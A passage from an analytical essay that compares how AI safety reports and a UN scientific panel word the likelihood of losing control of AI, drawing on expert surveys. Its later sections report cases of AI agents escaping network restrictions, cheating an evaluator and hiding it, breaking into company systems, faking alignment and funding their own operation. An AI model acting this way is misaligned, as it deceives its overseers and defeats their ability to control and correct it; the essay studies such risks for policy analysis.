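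The passage gives no probability for extremely rapid progress, and describes slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress as all compatible with the evidence. A reader who wants an overall figure has to supply the missing numbers. For example, if the chance that the capabilities appear is 50% with extremely rapid progress and 5% without it, a 10% chance of extremely rapid progress gives an overall chance of 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5%, or about 10%. A 60% chance gives 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5%, or 32%. Both figures are consistent with the passage. They cover only whether the capabilities appear, not whether AI systems would use them to undermine control. The 2026 chapter contains no equivalent passage.

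The report also uses severity to justify attention to risks that may be unlikely. The 2024 edition described some experts as seeing "low-likelihood risks that deserve consideration due to their high severity". People insure their houses against fire for the same reason, even though they don't expect one. Someone who thinks the probability is small can accept the 2024 wording, because it says only that the risks deserve consideration. The first two editions attributed this reasoning to the group with the lower estimate. The 2026 edition applies it to everyone who is not a sceptic, so even experts who consider loss of control likely appear to need its severity as a reason to care. The body of the 2025 chapter also hedged the severity, changing "high severity" to "high *potential* severity", and the 2026 statement keeps "potential".

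Finally, the report describes what researchers do not know. The January 2025 edition added a list of evidence gaps to the loss of control chapter. Drafters rarely explain such changes, but Bengio wrote in his foreword that the contributors had restructured the report to make it more relevant to policymakers, including by highlighting evidence gaps. The writers wanted more studies of current capabilities and of misalignment, more realistic mathematical models, and analysis of which capabilities an AI system would need to cause loss of control. They particularly wanted evidence from independent evaluators, because companies have a financial interest in the results of tests on their own products.

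Such a list is more useful than a general admission of uncertainty, since readers can later check which gaps have closed. By February 2026 there was more experimental evidence of deceptive behaviour in AI models, but the list still included detailed analysis of how loss of control might come about. Bengio and colleagues also added the question of how dangerous a model would have to be before safeguards should become mandatory. They concluded overall that there was too little evidence to say whether existing behaviour would develop into loss of control. That conclusion describes the state of research, so people could agree with it whether they think loss of control very likely or very unlikely.

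### The sentence in Singapore

*The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) quoted the January 2025 likelihood statement in its section on assessing the risk of loss of control. The document came out of an April 2025 meeting in Singapore, where more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries gathered to agree on priorities for AI safety research. It shared contributors with the report it quoted. Sören Mindermann had been scientific lead of the report's first two editions, and Bengio sat on the committee that planned the Singapore text.

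The quotation keeps the three groups and the phrase "modest-likelihood risk", but its wording differs slightly from the chapter's and probably comes from a summary elsewhere in the same edition. The likelihood statement includes the time frame, "within the next several years", and the sentence before it reports a broad consensus that current AI lacks the capabilities to pose the risk. This version is better to quote than the one in the chapter's key points because a reader who sees nothing else learns what experts agree on, what they disagree on and over what period.

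However, the statement's meaning changed when Tegmark and colleagues quoted it. In the body of the January 2025 chapter, the disagreement was about active loss of control. Tegmark and colleagues also counted cases in which people passively cede control to AI systems, and they did not note the difference. The difference matters because an expert might well think passive loss of control much more likely than active loss of control.

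The International AI Safety Report presents the disagreement as something policymakers have to work around, while Tegmark and colleagues saw it as a reason to fund research. They argued that the range of opinion showed a need for better evidence and better methods of risk assessment. This conclusion suits a document about research priorities, and experts at either end of the range could support it.

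A second meeting followed in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. The resulting document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), came out in July and no longer includes the quotation. It does not use the two-group version from February either, although Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 edition, contributed to it. The section on loss of control no longer describes how far experts disagree about its likelihood. Instead, Casper and Mindermann call the assessment of this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

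They were less reserved about recent developments. They described AI agents that had earned money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running, and reported "credible fears" among scientists that AI systems pursuing their own goals could soon spread online like an invasive species. This falls short of a likelihood statement because it reports what unnamed scientists fear, and only the word "credible" gives the writers' own judgement. But it is more alarming than any of the three editions' likelihood statements, and it lacks the balancing clause about experts who find the idea implausible.

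Casper and Mindermann described the timing of loss of control only as "soon", but they were more specific about other risks elsewhere in the document. They reported a broad expectation among scientists that the spread of powerful hacking abilities could cause disruption within months, and they thought a major AI-assisted biological attack might be possible within months or years.

They also kept, almost word for word, the 2025 document's statement that the evidence for the relevant capabilities is growing but current capabilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control". As support, they cited the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, whose writers had finished work about nineteen months earlier, before the release of o3.

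## How far apart are experts on the likelihood?

Expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly", as both full editions put it, and that phrase may understate the disagreement. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle half of the answers about losing control of AI spanned 29 percentage points. When a research group recruited people from opposite sides of the debate, the worried participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe more than 150 times as high as the sceptics did.

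The phrase also leaves out much of what researchers have measured, including the typical answer and some of the points on which experts differ. Their figures are easy to misread, because the studies below asked about disasters that might follow from loss of control, or about severe harm from AI in general. None of them asked about loss of control as the February 2026 edition defines it.

### The question about control

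Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). All had recently published at six leading AI venues. Each respondent was randomly given one of three questions about extinction. The one closest to loss of control went to 661 people and asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The question set no deadline.

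The median answer was 10%. The mean was higher, at 19.4%, because a minority gave very large numbers. Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of the answers spanned 29 points, but not where that range begins and ends. It must begin between zero and the median, so it must end between 29% and 39%. At least a quarter of the respondents therefore said 29% or more, and at least three quarters said 39% or less.

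These figures fit the report's older wording better than its newer wording. If "likely" means more than an even chance, fewer than a quarter of these researchers considered a catastrophic loss of control likely. About half put the chance at 10% or more, which is hard to call implausible. Many of them would have fitted best in the middle group of the 2024 and 2025 editions, which the 2026 edition merged with the more worried group.

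When 162 researchers were asked the same question in 2022, their answers had the same median and spread. Expectations about the pace of AI changed much more. In 2022, respondents collectively gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and a year later that date had moved to 2047. Because the 2022 sample was small, this is only weak evidence that estimates of this risk do not simply follow expectations about speed.

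### Newer panels and narrower questions

Experts in recent studies have mostly estimated how likely a defined amount of harm is by a fixed date. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, and 125 said they had expertise in AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones.

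Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that such systems might cause by 2030. The worst level included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave this level about 17% if companies and governments carried on as before, and 9% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. This threshold is much lower than extinction, and an event could meet it without any lasting loss of control. For example, a misaligned trading system could destroy more than $100 billion before its owner switched it off.

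The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of its standing expert panel in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. For the period to 2100, the median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

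An expert's overall figure depends on how likely they think rapid progress is, as with the January 2025 edition's conditional statement. The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to find the sources of disagreement directly, and the last row of the table comes from its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

| Study | Who answered | Outcome and deadline | Central estimate | Spread |
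|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 661 AI authors | Extinction or permanent disempowerment because people cannot control AI; no deadline | Median 10% | Middle half spans 29 points |
| Saeri and colleagues | 125 experts on misaligned AI | Catastrophic harm from AI pursuing its own goals, by 2030 | Mean about 17%, or 9% with precautions | Experts "diverge sharply" on catastrophic outcomes |
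| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid | The summary gives medians only |
| Forecasting Research Institute, collaboration | 22 people chosen because they disagreed | AI-caused existential catastrophe, by 2100 | 20% among the concerned, 0.12% among sceptics | About 167-fold between the groups |

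The most extreme estimates are even further apart. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who considers it effectively zero. Such figures are little evidence of what experts in general think, and they may not even refer to the same event. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) notes that some people who talk about "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

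### What divides them

In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned participants were all specialists in the field, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on general questions. Together they looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds most. Neither side moved much towards the other. The institute estimated that the answer to one of the best questions would close the gap of twenty percentage points by only about one point.

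The two groups were much closer about the distant future. When asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group gave 40%. So the sceptics accepted that AI could go very badly wrong, but they doubted that it would destroy or permanently cripple humanity this century. Because the institute picked participants who disagreed, the gap between the groups does not show how many experts hold each view.

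The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 surveys suggest that slower expected progress does not explain why superforecasters are calmer than experts. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Superforecasters also gave a higher probability than experts that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage (70% versus 62%).

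Experts disagree partly about what would happen after a smaller disaster. In the 2026 risk survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether a catastrophe would ever reach a tenth of humanity, because some expected warning events to lead to protective rules first.

Field ran a survey to look for the beliefs behind the estimates. Of the 1,090 people invited, mostly authors of machine learning papers, 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, and their answers formed two clusters. In one, AI is seen as a *controllable tool*. On this view, future systems will have no goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the other, AI is seen as an *uncontrollable agent*. Advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control,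 on this view, and researchers should worry about catastrophe.

The professions seem to disagree most about whether people could stop AI systems that behave badly. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.3 on whether people can always turn such systems off, while academics averaged 2.9 and industry staff 2.7. The professions roughly agreed on whether drives towards self-preservation will emerge, with safety researchers averaging 3.7 and academics and industry staff about 3.4. However, safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and most came through the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

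Field suggests that some scepticism stems from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of the respondents, 63% knew at most the name of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew it better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and it could arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also had respondents read short passages about AI, some on its dangers, and found no statistically significant change in their opinions. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need better information.

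About 77% of the sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The clusters therefore don't divide experts neatly into two camps. Holding both views is coherent and probably common, but it has no obvious place in a sentence that contrasts believers with sceptics.

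In their comments, participants in the study by Saeri and colleagues had a similar dispute over what AI systems are. One objected that AI has no goals of its own and only reflects the human values built into it. Another replied that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while doing its assigned task is pursuing a goal in conflict with a human one, whatever happens inside it. A third expected many narrow systems to cause smaller failures, and so gave less weight to the extremes than someone who imagined a single superintelligence. Experiments will not settle some of this disagreement because it is about the meaning of words.

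### What these numbers cannot show

Small changes in a question can change the answer a great deal. Grace and colleagues also asked 1,321 other respondents for the probability that AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment for any reason. Their median answer was 5%, half the figure for inability to control AI alone, even though one cause of an outcome cannot be more probable than all its causes combined. Respondents were assigned questions at random, so the wording probably explains much of the difference. Naming a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

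Other changes have had much larger effects. In an earlier study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI to be nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning. In *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods, Grace doubts that this undermines the researchers' answers, because someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to write a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a reasonable reply, but it does not explain why the narrower question received the higher median.

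Open-ended questions give a different impression. When researchers said what worried them in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. This can be consistent with a median of 10%, where half of researchers give it at least a 10% chance, because a researcher may think extinction possible and still worry more about harms that are already happening. A drafter who printed only one of these figures would mislead readers.

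Even specialists in forecasting can misreport such figures. According to readers' comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had presented some answers as the probability of different rates of AI progress. It had asked experts to predict what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected. The 23% figure for rapid progress therefore cannot be used to weight the panel's 2% and 10% in a single combined forecast.

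Estimates depend on who answers as well as on the question. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and people who worry about AI may have been keener to respond. Grace argues that this had little effect, since the invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who answered the first question reached the end, and respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5% across the extinction questions. The last point is the strongest, because such people had little reason to take the survey to raise the alarm. A self-selected group can give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% to a similar question at a public event at Harvard.

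In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some critics object to the survey itself. They complain that a preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. This objection is about priorities, so it could be right even if every number in the survey were accurate.

The level of concern a report describes also depends on who counts as an expert. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and that their own panel may be unusually worried. A drafter who counts only safety researchers will report more concern than one who counts everyone who publishes on machine learning, and a drafter who values a good forecasting record over technical knowledge will report less. No choice is neutral, because nobody has a record of predicting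 the loss of control of advanced AI.

Individual experts are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in forecasts. The other half came from uncertainty within each expert's forecast. The questions covered AI progress in general, but if the same is true of loss of control, disagreement between experts is only part of the uncertainty about its likelihood.

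Agreement among experts would not settle the matter either, because an average of guesses is still a guess. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the broader of the two questions above. Their median was 10%, with nine tenths of the estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, and almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. The models agreed far more closely than human experts have, but they learned from much of the same text, so their similar answers are much weaker evidence than 241 independent ones would be. Human experts also read each other's work, so their estimates are not fully independent.

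### What a drafter could add to "some experts"

A drafter who decides to include such numbers in a consensus report could truthfully write, "In a 2023 survey, about half of the 661 AI researchers asked put at least a 10% probability on human extinction or permanent disempowerment resulting from people's inability to control AI." The drafter should also give the 15% response rate and note that the median answer to a broader question was lower. The survey does not support the statement "experts put the risk of losing control at 10%", which leaves out extinction and disempowerment and presents a median as a consensus.

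"Most experts consider it unlikely" would also be true of those 661 researchers, in the everyday sense of less than an even chance. But that statement alone would omit that a quarter of them gave 29% or more. A drafter who wanted to avoid percentages could write that most of the researchers surveyed thought such a catastrophe improbable, but many gave it a substantial probability.

Knowing what experts disagree about may be more useful to an official than any median estimate, because it suggests what to watch. A second sentence could read, "Experts disagree in particular about whether people could shut down a misbehaving system, and whether smaller accidents would bring effective safeguards in time." The evidence is one small survey and one forecasting panel's written reasons, so "in particular" may be slightly too strong.

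## How has the United Nations scientific panel worded the same question?

The UN panel has addressed loss of control in two documents, neither of which gives a probability. The wording changed a good deal between them. The preliminary report of July 2026 says that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as they gain autonomy, but it does not define loss of control or mention that experts disagree about it. The thematic brief of September 2026 defines the term, describes the disagreement and states that nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely the worst outcomes are.

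### How the panel works

General Assembly resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025 created the panel. Its 40 seats attracted more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries, as Shein reported in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (2026). The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 for three years. The preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) lists members from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Members serve in a personal capacity, so two American scientists help write this assessment even though the US government is not on the list of governments behind the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The elected co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

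The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI, so the panel's statements about loss of control do not cover weapons. The resolution also lets the panel issue thematic briefs between annual reports whenever it considers them necessary, so it could publish an assessment of the summer's incident in September.

Governments do not approve the panel's text. According to its September press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. The panel wrote the preliminary report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. In its account of that process, the panel mentions no round of government comments and no outside reviewers, and it describes the report as a foundation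 for consulting external experts later. Far more people review the International AI Safety Report before publication.

Nine officials from UN bodies served as rapporteurs, and three editors employed through the United Nations University answered to the panel on substance. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund contributed money or other support. A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the report left open how the panel's independence is "understood, secured and demonstrated". Their complaint is reasonable, because outsiders can check a published record of who commented on what more easily than a promise not to take instructions.

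The panel's rules for agreeing on wording are also unclear. According to a disclaimer in the preliminary report, the text represents "a broad consensus among its members" and no member has to endorse every point. Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where the panel presumably meant "unanimous". The disclaimer does not mention a vote, a threshold or a way to record dissent, and the report's contents list no page of differing views. The disclaimer also does not give the co-chairs final authority over wording, which Bengio has as Chair of the International AI Safety Report.

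A member who thought a sentence about loss of control was too strong could therefore stay silent and rely on the disclaimer. But the disclaimer covers every sentence in the report, so a reader cannot tell whether all 40 members agreed with a given sentence or ten of them disliked it. Readers could learn more from Ciarán Seoighe's two notes in the interim International AI Safety Report, because they identified what one member objected to.

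### Loss of control in the preliminary report

The preliminary report covers subjects from farming to child safety and has only a few scattered sentences on loss of control. In the main passage, which is in a section on AI agents, the panel wrote that as people grant AI systems greater agency, "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly". It added that current oversight cannot adequately manage this risk, partly because existing methods do not reliably catch models that fake agreement with their training or that recognise when they are being tested.

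This sentence gives the direction of change in the risk but not its starting level. A risk that grows significantly might go from one in a million to one in ten thousand, or from 10% to 30%, so members who hold either view could accept the wording. The passage also has no reference, unlike most of the points around it.

A few lines later, the panel uses the word "likelihood" about loss of control. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress. The panel added that this "also increases the likelihood of loss of control", because people would find it harder to control systems that might eventually outsmart them. It is unclear from the grammar whether this is the panel's own judgement or part of what the forecasters expect. Again, the sentence describes the likelihood as rising but doesn't give its level.

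The report's executive summary also uses stronger wording than its chapter on governance. The chapter says that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous systems "remain underdeveloped", while the summary, which far more officials will read, says that such methods "are lacking". The summary's wording suggests that researchers have nothing reliable at all, rather than something to build on.

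The executive summary also says there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". That is true, but the lack of a guarantee is compatible with almost any probability. Shein reported the statement more strongly, as a finding that nobody can guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The report says separately that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", so Shein seems to have combined the two statements. Bengio also told UN News (2026) about what science "currently cannot guarantee", and linked this to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

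There is a similar difference between the panel's report and its website. The body of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* says that evaluation methods and governance frameworks "are not keeping pace" with AI. The web page presenting the report gives the central warning as "current safeguards cannot keep pace". Spending more on safeguards could fix the problem as the report words it, but "cannot" implies that this would not work.

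The panel's biggest omission is disagreement about loss of control. The panel describes its mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements, and it did this well on economics. It reported forecasts of AI's effect on productivity that differ by a factor of ten, gave the median from a large survey of economists and other experts, and noted in a footnote that most of the disagreement was about how labour markets would absorb AI, not how fast AI would advance. On loss of control, it gave no range or median and attributed no view to "some experts". Yet it cited the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report several times, and that report has a sentence about expert disagreement that the panel could have used.

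Loss of control also does not appear among the panel's seven examples of questions on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", which include the malicious use of biology and the effect of AI on jobs. These are only examples, so the panel may not have considered the evidence on loss of control any firmer. But an official comparing the two assessments would find the July report more worrying than the February one, and would learn less from it about how many experts would dispute that worry.

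### What happened in the summer of 2026

The thematic brief examines events between May and July 2026, when OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were meant to be separate, cheated an evaluator, and tried to hide the cheating. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps, but people eventually stopped the activity.

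The incident went further than the cases researchers had discussed before. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* compares it with two earlier episodes involving Anthropic's model Claude. In one, Claude carried out most of an operation by itself, but people directed and supervised it. In the other, Claude broke out of a test environment because a simulated user had told it to, and it did not attack anyone else. In the summer 2026 incident, nobody told the agents to break out, and another company's systems were affected.

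The panel relied on disclosures by both companies, wider research and an investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The agents' actions are fairly well established, partly because Hugging Face, which was affected by them, had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI. The reasons for those actions are less certain. OpenAI engaged METR and another organisation, Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR's review would be brief and would answer a specific set of questions rather than fully investigate root causes.

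Other developers soon reported incidents of their own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt at concealment. These cases make it harder to treat OpenAI's incident as a fluke, but they also depended heavily on ordinary mistakes in setting up a test.

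### How the brief words the risk

The panel changed its approach in September, as a comparison of the two documents shows.

| | Preliminary report, July 2026 | Thematic brief, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of loss of control | None | Humans cannot reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system |
| Likelihood | "grows significantly" as systems gain agency | No reliable estimate for the most extreme outcomes |
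| Expert disagreement | Not mentioned for this risk | Some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, while others consider it "highly unlikely" |
| Evidence | Mostly laboratory tests | A real incident, with wider research |

The panel's definition is broader than the February 2026 one, under which the summer's events were not a loss of control because OpenAI could still stop its agents. Whether the events meet the panel's definition depends on the word "reliably". People did stop the agents, but only after several barriers had failed, and a barrier that holds some of the time is not reliable. The panel avoided a verdict, and its summary of the brief calls the incident a warning of "one possible route" to loss of control.

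A broad definition places a contained incident and a permanent catastrophe on the same scale, so officials can learn from the first without waiting for the second. It also makes likelihood harder to state, because a minor loss of control is much more probable than a disastrous one. The panel dealt with this by referring specifically to "severe" loss of control, for which the brief gives no probability or date. This wording leaves open that less severe kinds may already have occurred. But "severe" has no published threshold, so readers could disagree about which incidents qualify.

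In its brief, the panel also establishes what the agents did in the incident before considering how the same mechanisms could lead to more serious harm in more capable systems. A reader who finds the second part speculative can still accept the first. The February edition of the International AI Safety Report instead mixes observation with forecast when it states that current systems show "early signs" of dangerous capabilities, because "early" implies that more will follow.

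The brief says some experts consider outcomes like human marginalisation or extinction plausible, while others "dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely". It adds that "[n]o reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available". This avoids the ambiguity of the February report's "uncertain likelihood" by making clear that nobody has a sound way to work out the chance.

That wording leans slightly against the sceptics, since to "dismiss" a scenario sounds hastier than to judge it improbable. If no reliable estimate exists, neither the sceptics who put the chance near zero nor the people who put it at 99% have a reliable basis for doing so. However, sceptics who found loss of control "implausible" in the February text now consider extreme outcomes "highly unlikely", which is easier to defend because it doesn't rule them out.

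According to the press release, the brief "does not predict severe loss of control", but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This second point guards against the common misreading of "we can't tell" as "it's unlikely". The panel gives up little by including it, because members who think a catastrophe very improbable can still agree that ignorance is not evidence of safety. No edition of the International AI Safety Report makes the point as directly in its likelihood statements.

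The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that leaders could read it during the General Assembly's high-level week. Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days later. Governments therefore had an assessment within about two months of the events, but its wording had been edited less than a finished report's would be. The panel promised to post updated versions on the same web page and list the earlier ones below. If it does, readers will be able to see which sentences about loss of control changed. They can't do this with the International AI Safety Report because its drafts are confidential.

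### The press release and the co-chair

The press release accompanying the brief is worded considerably more dramatically. It acknowledges what it calls the default interpretation, that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities. But it also describes a "more insidious and grave concern" that the way developers now train agents can give them their own goals, and that such agents may "knowingly violate safety instructions" and hide what they have done.

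The panel then left open whether today's safeguards would hold against agents that understood them well enough to get past them. In the next sentence, which begins "In simple terms", it concluded that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". The simplification changed the meaning from safeguards that might fail in future to safeguards that are already failing.

Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) used the most confident sentence in the press release as its headline and opened with it as the panel's warning. The article includes the more careful wording further down, but it omits the most cautious point, that the panel declined in its brief to predict severe loss of control.

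Bengio's own statement was also stronger than the panel's summary of the brief. He said that the three conditions researchers had long warned about (a misaligned goal, enough capability and a permissive environment) had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents were still in training and testing when they acted, so this was partly a laboratory event, but the systems they broke into were real.

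His list also differs from the February 2026 report, which he chaired. The report refers to the capabilities needed to undermine human control, which might include evading detection for long periods and surviving attempts at shutdown. The press release refers to whatever capability the agent needs to pursue its misaligned goal, which is much less if the goal is to do well on a test by cheating. All three conditions in the press release can be present in an incident that people contain within weeks, so their presence together is weaker evidence of an approaching catastrophe than the headline suggests.

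The press release also included a calmer comment from Qinghua Lu, a panel member who works on AI engineering and safety. Lu said "We are not starting from zero", because aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. Lu added that these practices might not be enough for more capable agents. Lu's comments did not contradict Bengio's, but they gave journalists something different to quote.

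### Criticism of the wording

The main published objection is that the panel blames the AI system. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that OpenAI's system did not malfunction. They say a harmful shortcut was the logical result of a fixed goal, limited legitimate options and weakly enforced rules. In their view, the panel presented a familiar failure of secure design and oversight as a new technical problem called loss of control.

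The two explanations are closer than they sound. The panel also traced misaligned goals to training, including "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. And a developer's carelessness can lead an agent to behave in ways the developer never intended. The disagreement matters mainly for what governments do next. The obvious response is alignment research if the cause is a property of the model, and a lawsuit or a fine if it is the company's conduct.

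Tucker and colleagues are more persuasive on vocabulary. In a note in the brief, the panel explains that words such as "goal", "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. Yet elsewhere the panel wrote that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of a group of agents, and compared their written reasoning to motivated reasoning, a human bias. "Willingly" is hard to read as shorthand for anything observable. The press release has the same problem with "knowingly", and it lacks the explanatory note. The critics also object to the word "lying", which Bengio has used about AI agents on his blog.

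Their claim is also too strong. They write that an agent's written reasoning reflects only which outputs are plausible given its training data and context. Even if that is correct, the text can help predict what the agent will do, which is what an overseer needs to know. The panel would have avoided much of this dispute by describing what the agents did without saying what they were willing to do.

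Tucker and colleagues also criticise the likelihood passage. They regard "no reliable estimate" as only apparently neutral, because it still presents human extinction as a reason for concern. They argue that governments could respond to the incident by holding the company liable, without relying on a contested story about catastrophe. This argument works well for the incident, because objecting to a break-in doesn't require a probability of extinction, but it works less well for severe loss of control. The brief discusses liability but notes that it is difficult to apply to advanced AI, partly because some losses would be too large for a single firm to cover. A permanent loss of control would be an extreme example.

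Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the definition of AI in the panel's July report makes the people who design and build these systems less visible than the OECD and EU definitions do. The report's sentence on loss of control has the same weakness, since the risk grows as systems "are granted greater agency", with no mention of who grants it. The September brief's note on vocabulary attributed the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The panel may have accepted the criticism, or it may simply have had a particular company to write about.

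Others thought the panel's conclusions were, if anything, restrained. IAPS called the incident a "clear warning shot" and predicted that the combination of advanced capabilities and gaps in control "will likely lead to more significant incidents". The panel's 40 members did not make that prediction in their summary of the brief, although many of them may well expect a more significant incident, which is a much lower threshold than severe loss of control.

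### What remains of the February 2026 statement

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but could not yet cause loss of control. By July, agents had got past the defences of two technology companies without step-by-step human direction. Under Bengio and colleagues' own definition, this incident did not prove them wrong, because people regained control with bearable losses. But it weakened the evidence for their judgement, which came largely from laboratory tests.

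The February report also relied on the fact that agents lost track of longer tasks, and the evidence on this has changed even more. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), published in November, found that public models could complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. METR counts a task length as within reach if a model succeeds half the time. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. If it had doubled every seven months, the pace quoted in the February report, it would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026.

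The comparison is rough because METR used new and harder tasks for the latest figure. But METR's estimate of the current pace, a doubling every 3.6 months, is also faster than the four to seven months the UN panel gave in July, so the panel's figure was out of date within five months. The panel had partly anticipated this, warning that some of the results it cited on AI research tasks were "a floor, not a ceiling".

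Neither the incident nor METR's 27-hour figure shows that a model could escape human control, which under the February definition would probably require keeping itself running for months against determined opposition. METR's tasks are mostly in software and have checkable answers, and nobody tries to stop the model while it works. Succeeding half the time may be enough for an agent that can try again unnoticed, but not for one that people would shut down after its first failure.

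The February sentence is therefore still defensible as a claim about severe, lasting loss of control, but officials should no longer read it as describing what AI agents can do. The UN panel's next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. If METR's trend continues, the length of the tasks models can complete will have roughly tripled again by then.

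## How does the IPCC phrase unlikely outcomes with severe effects?

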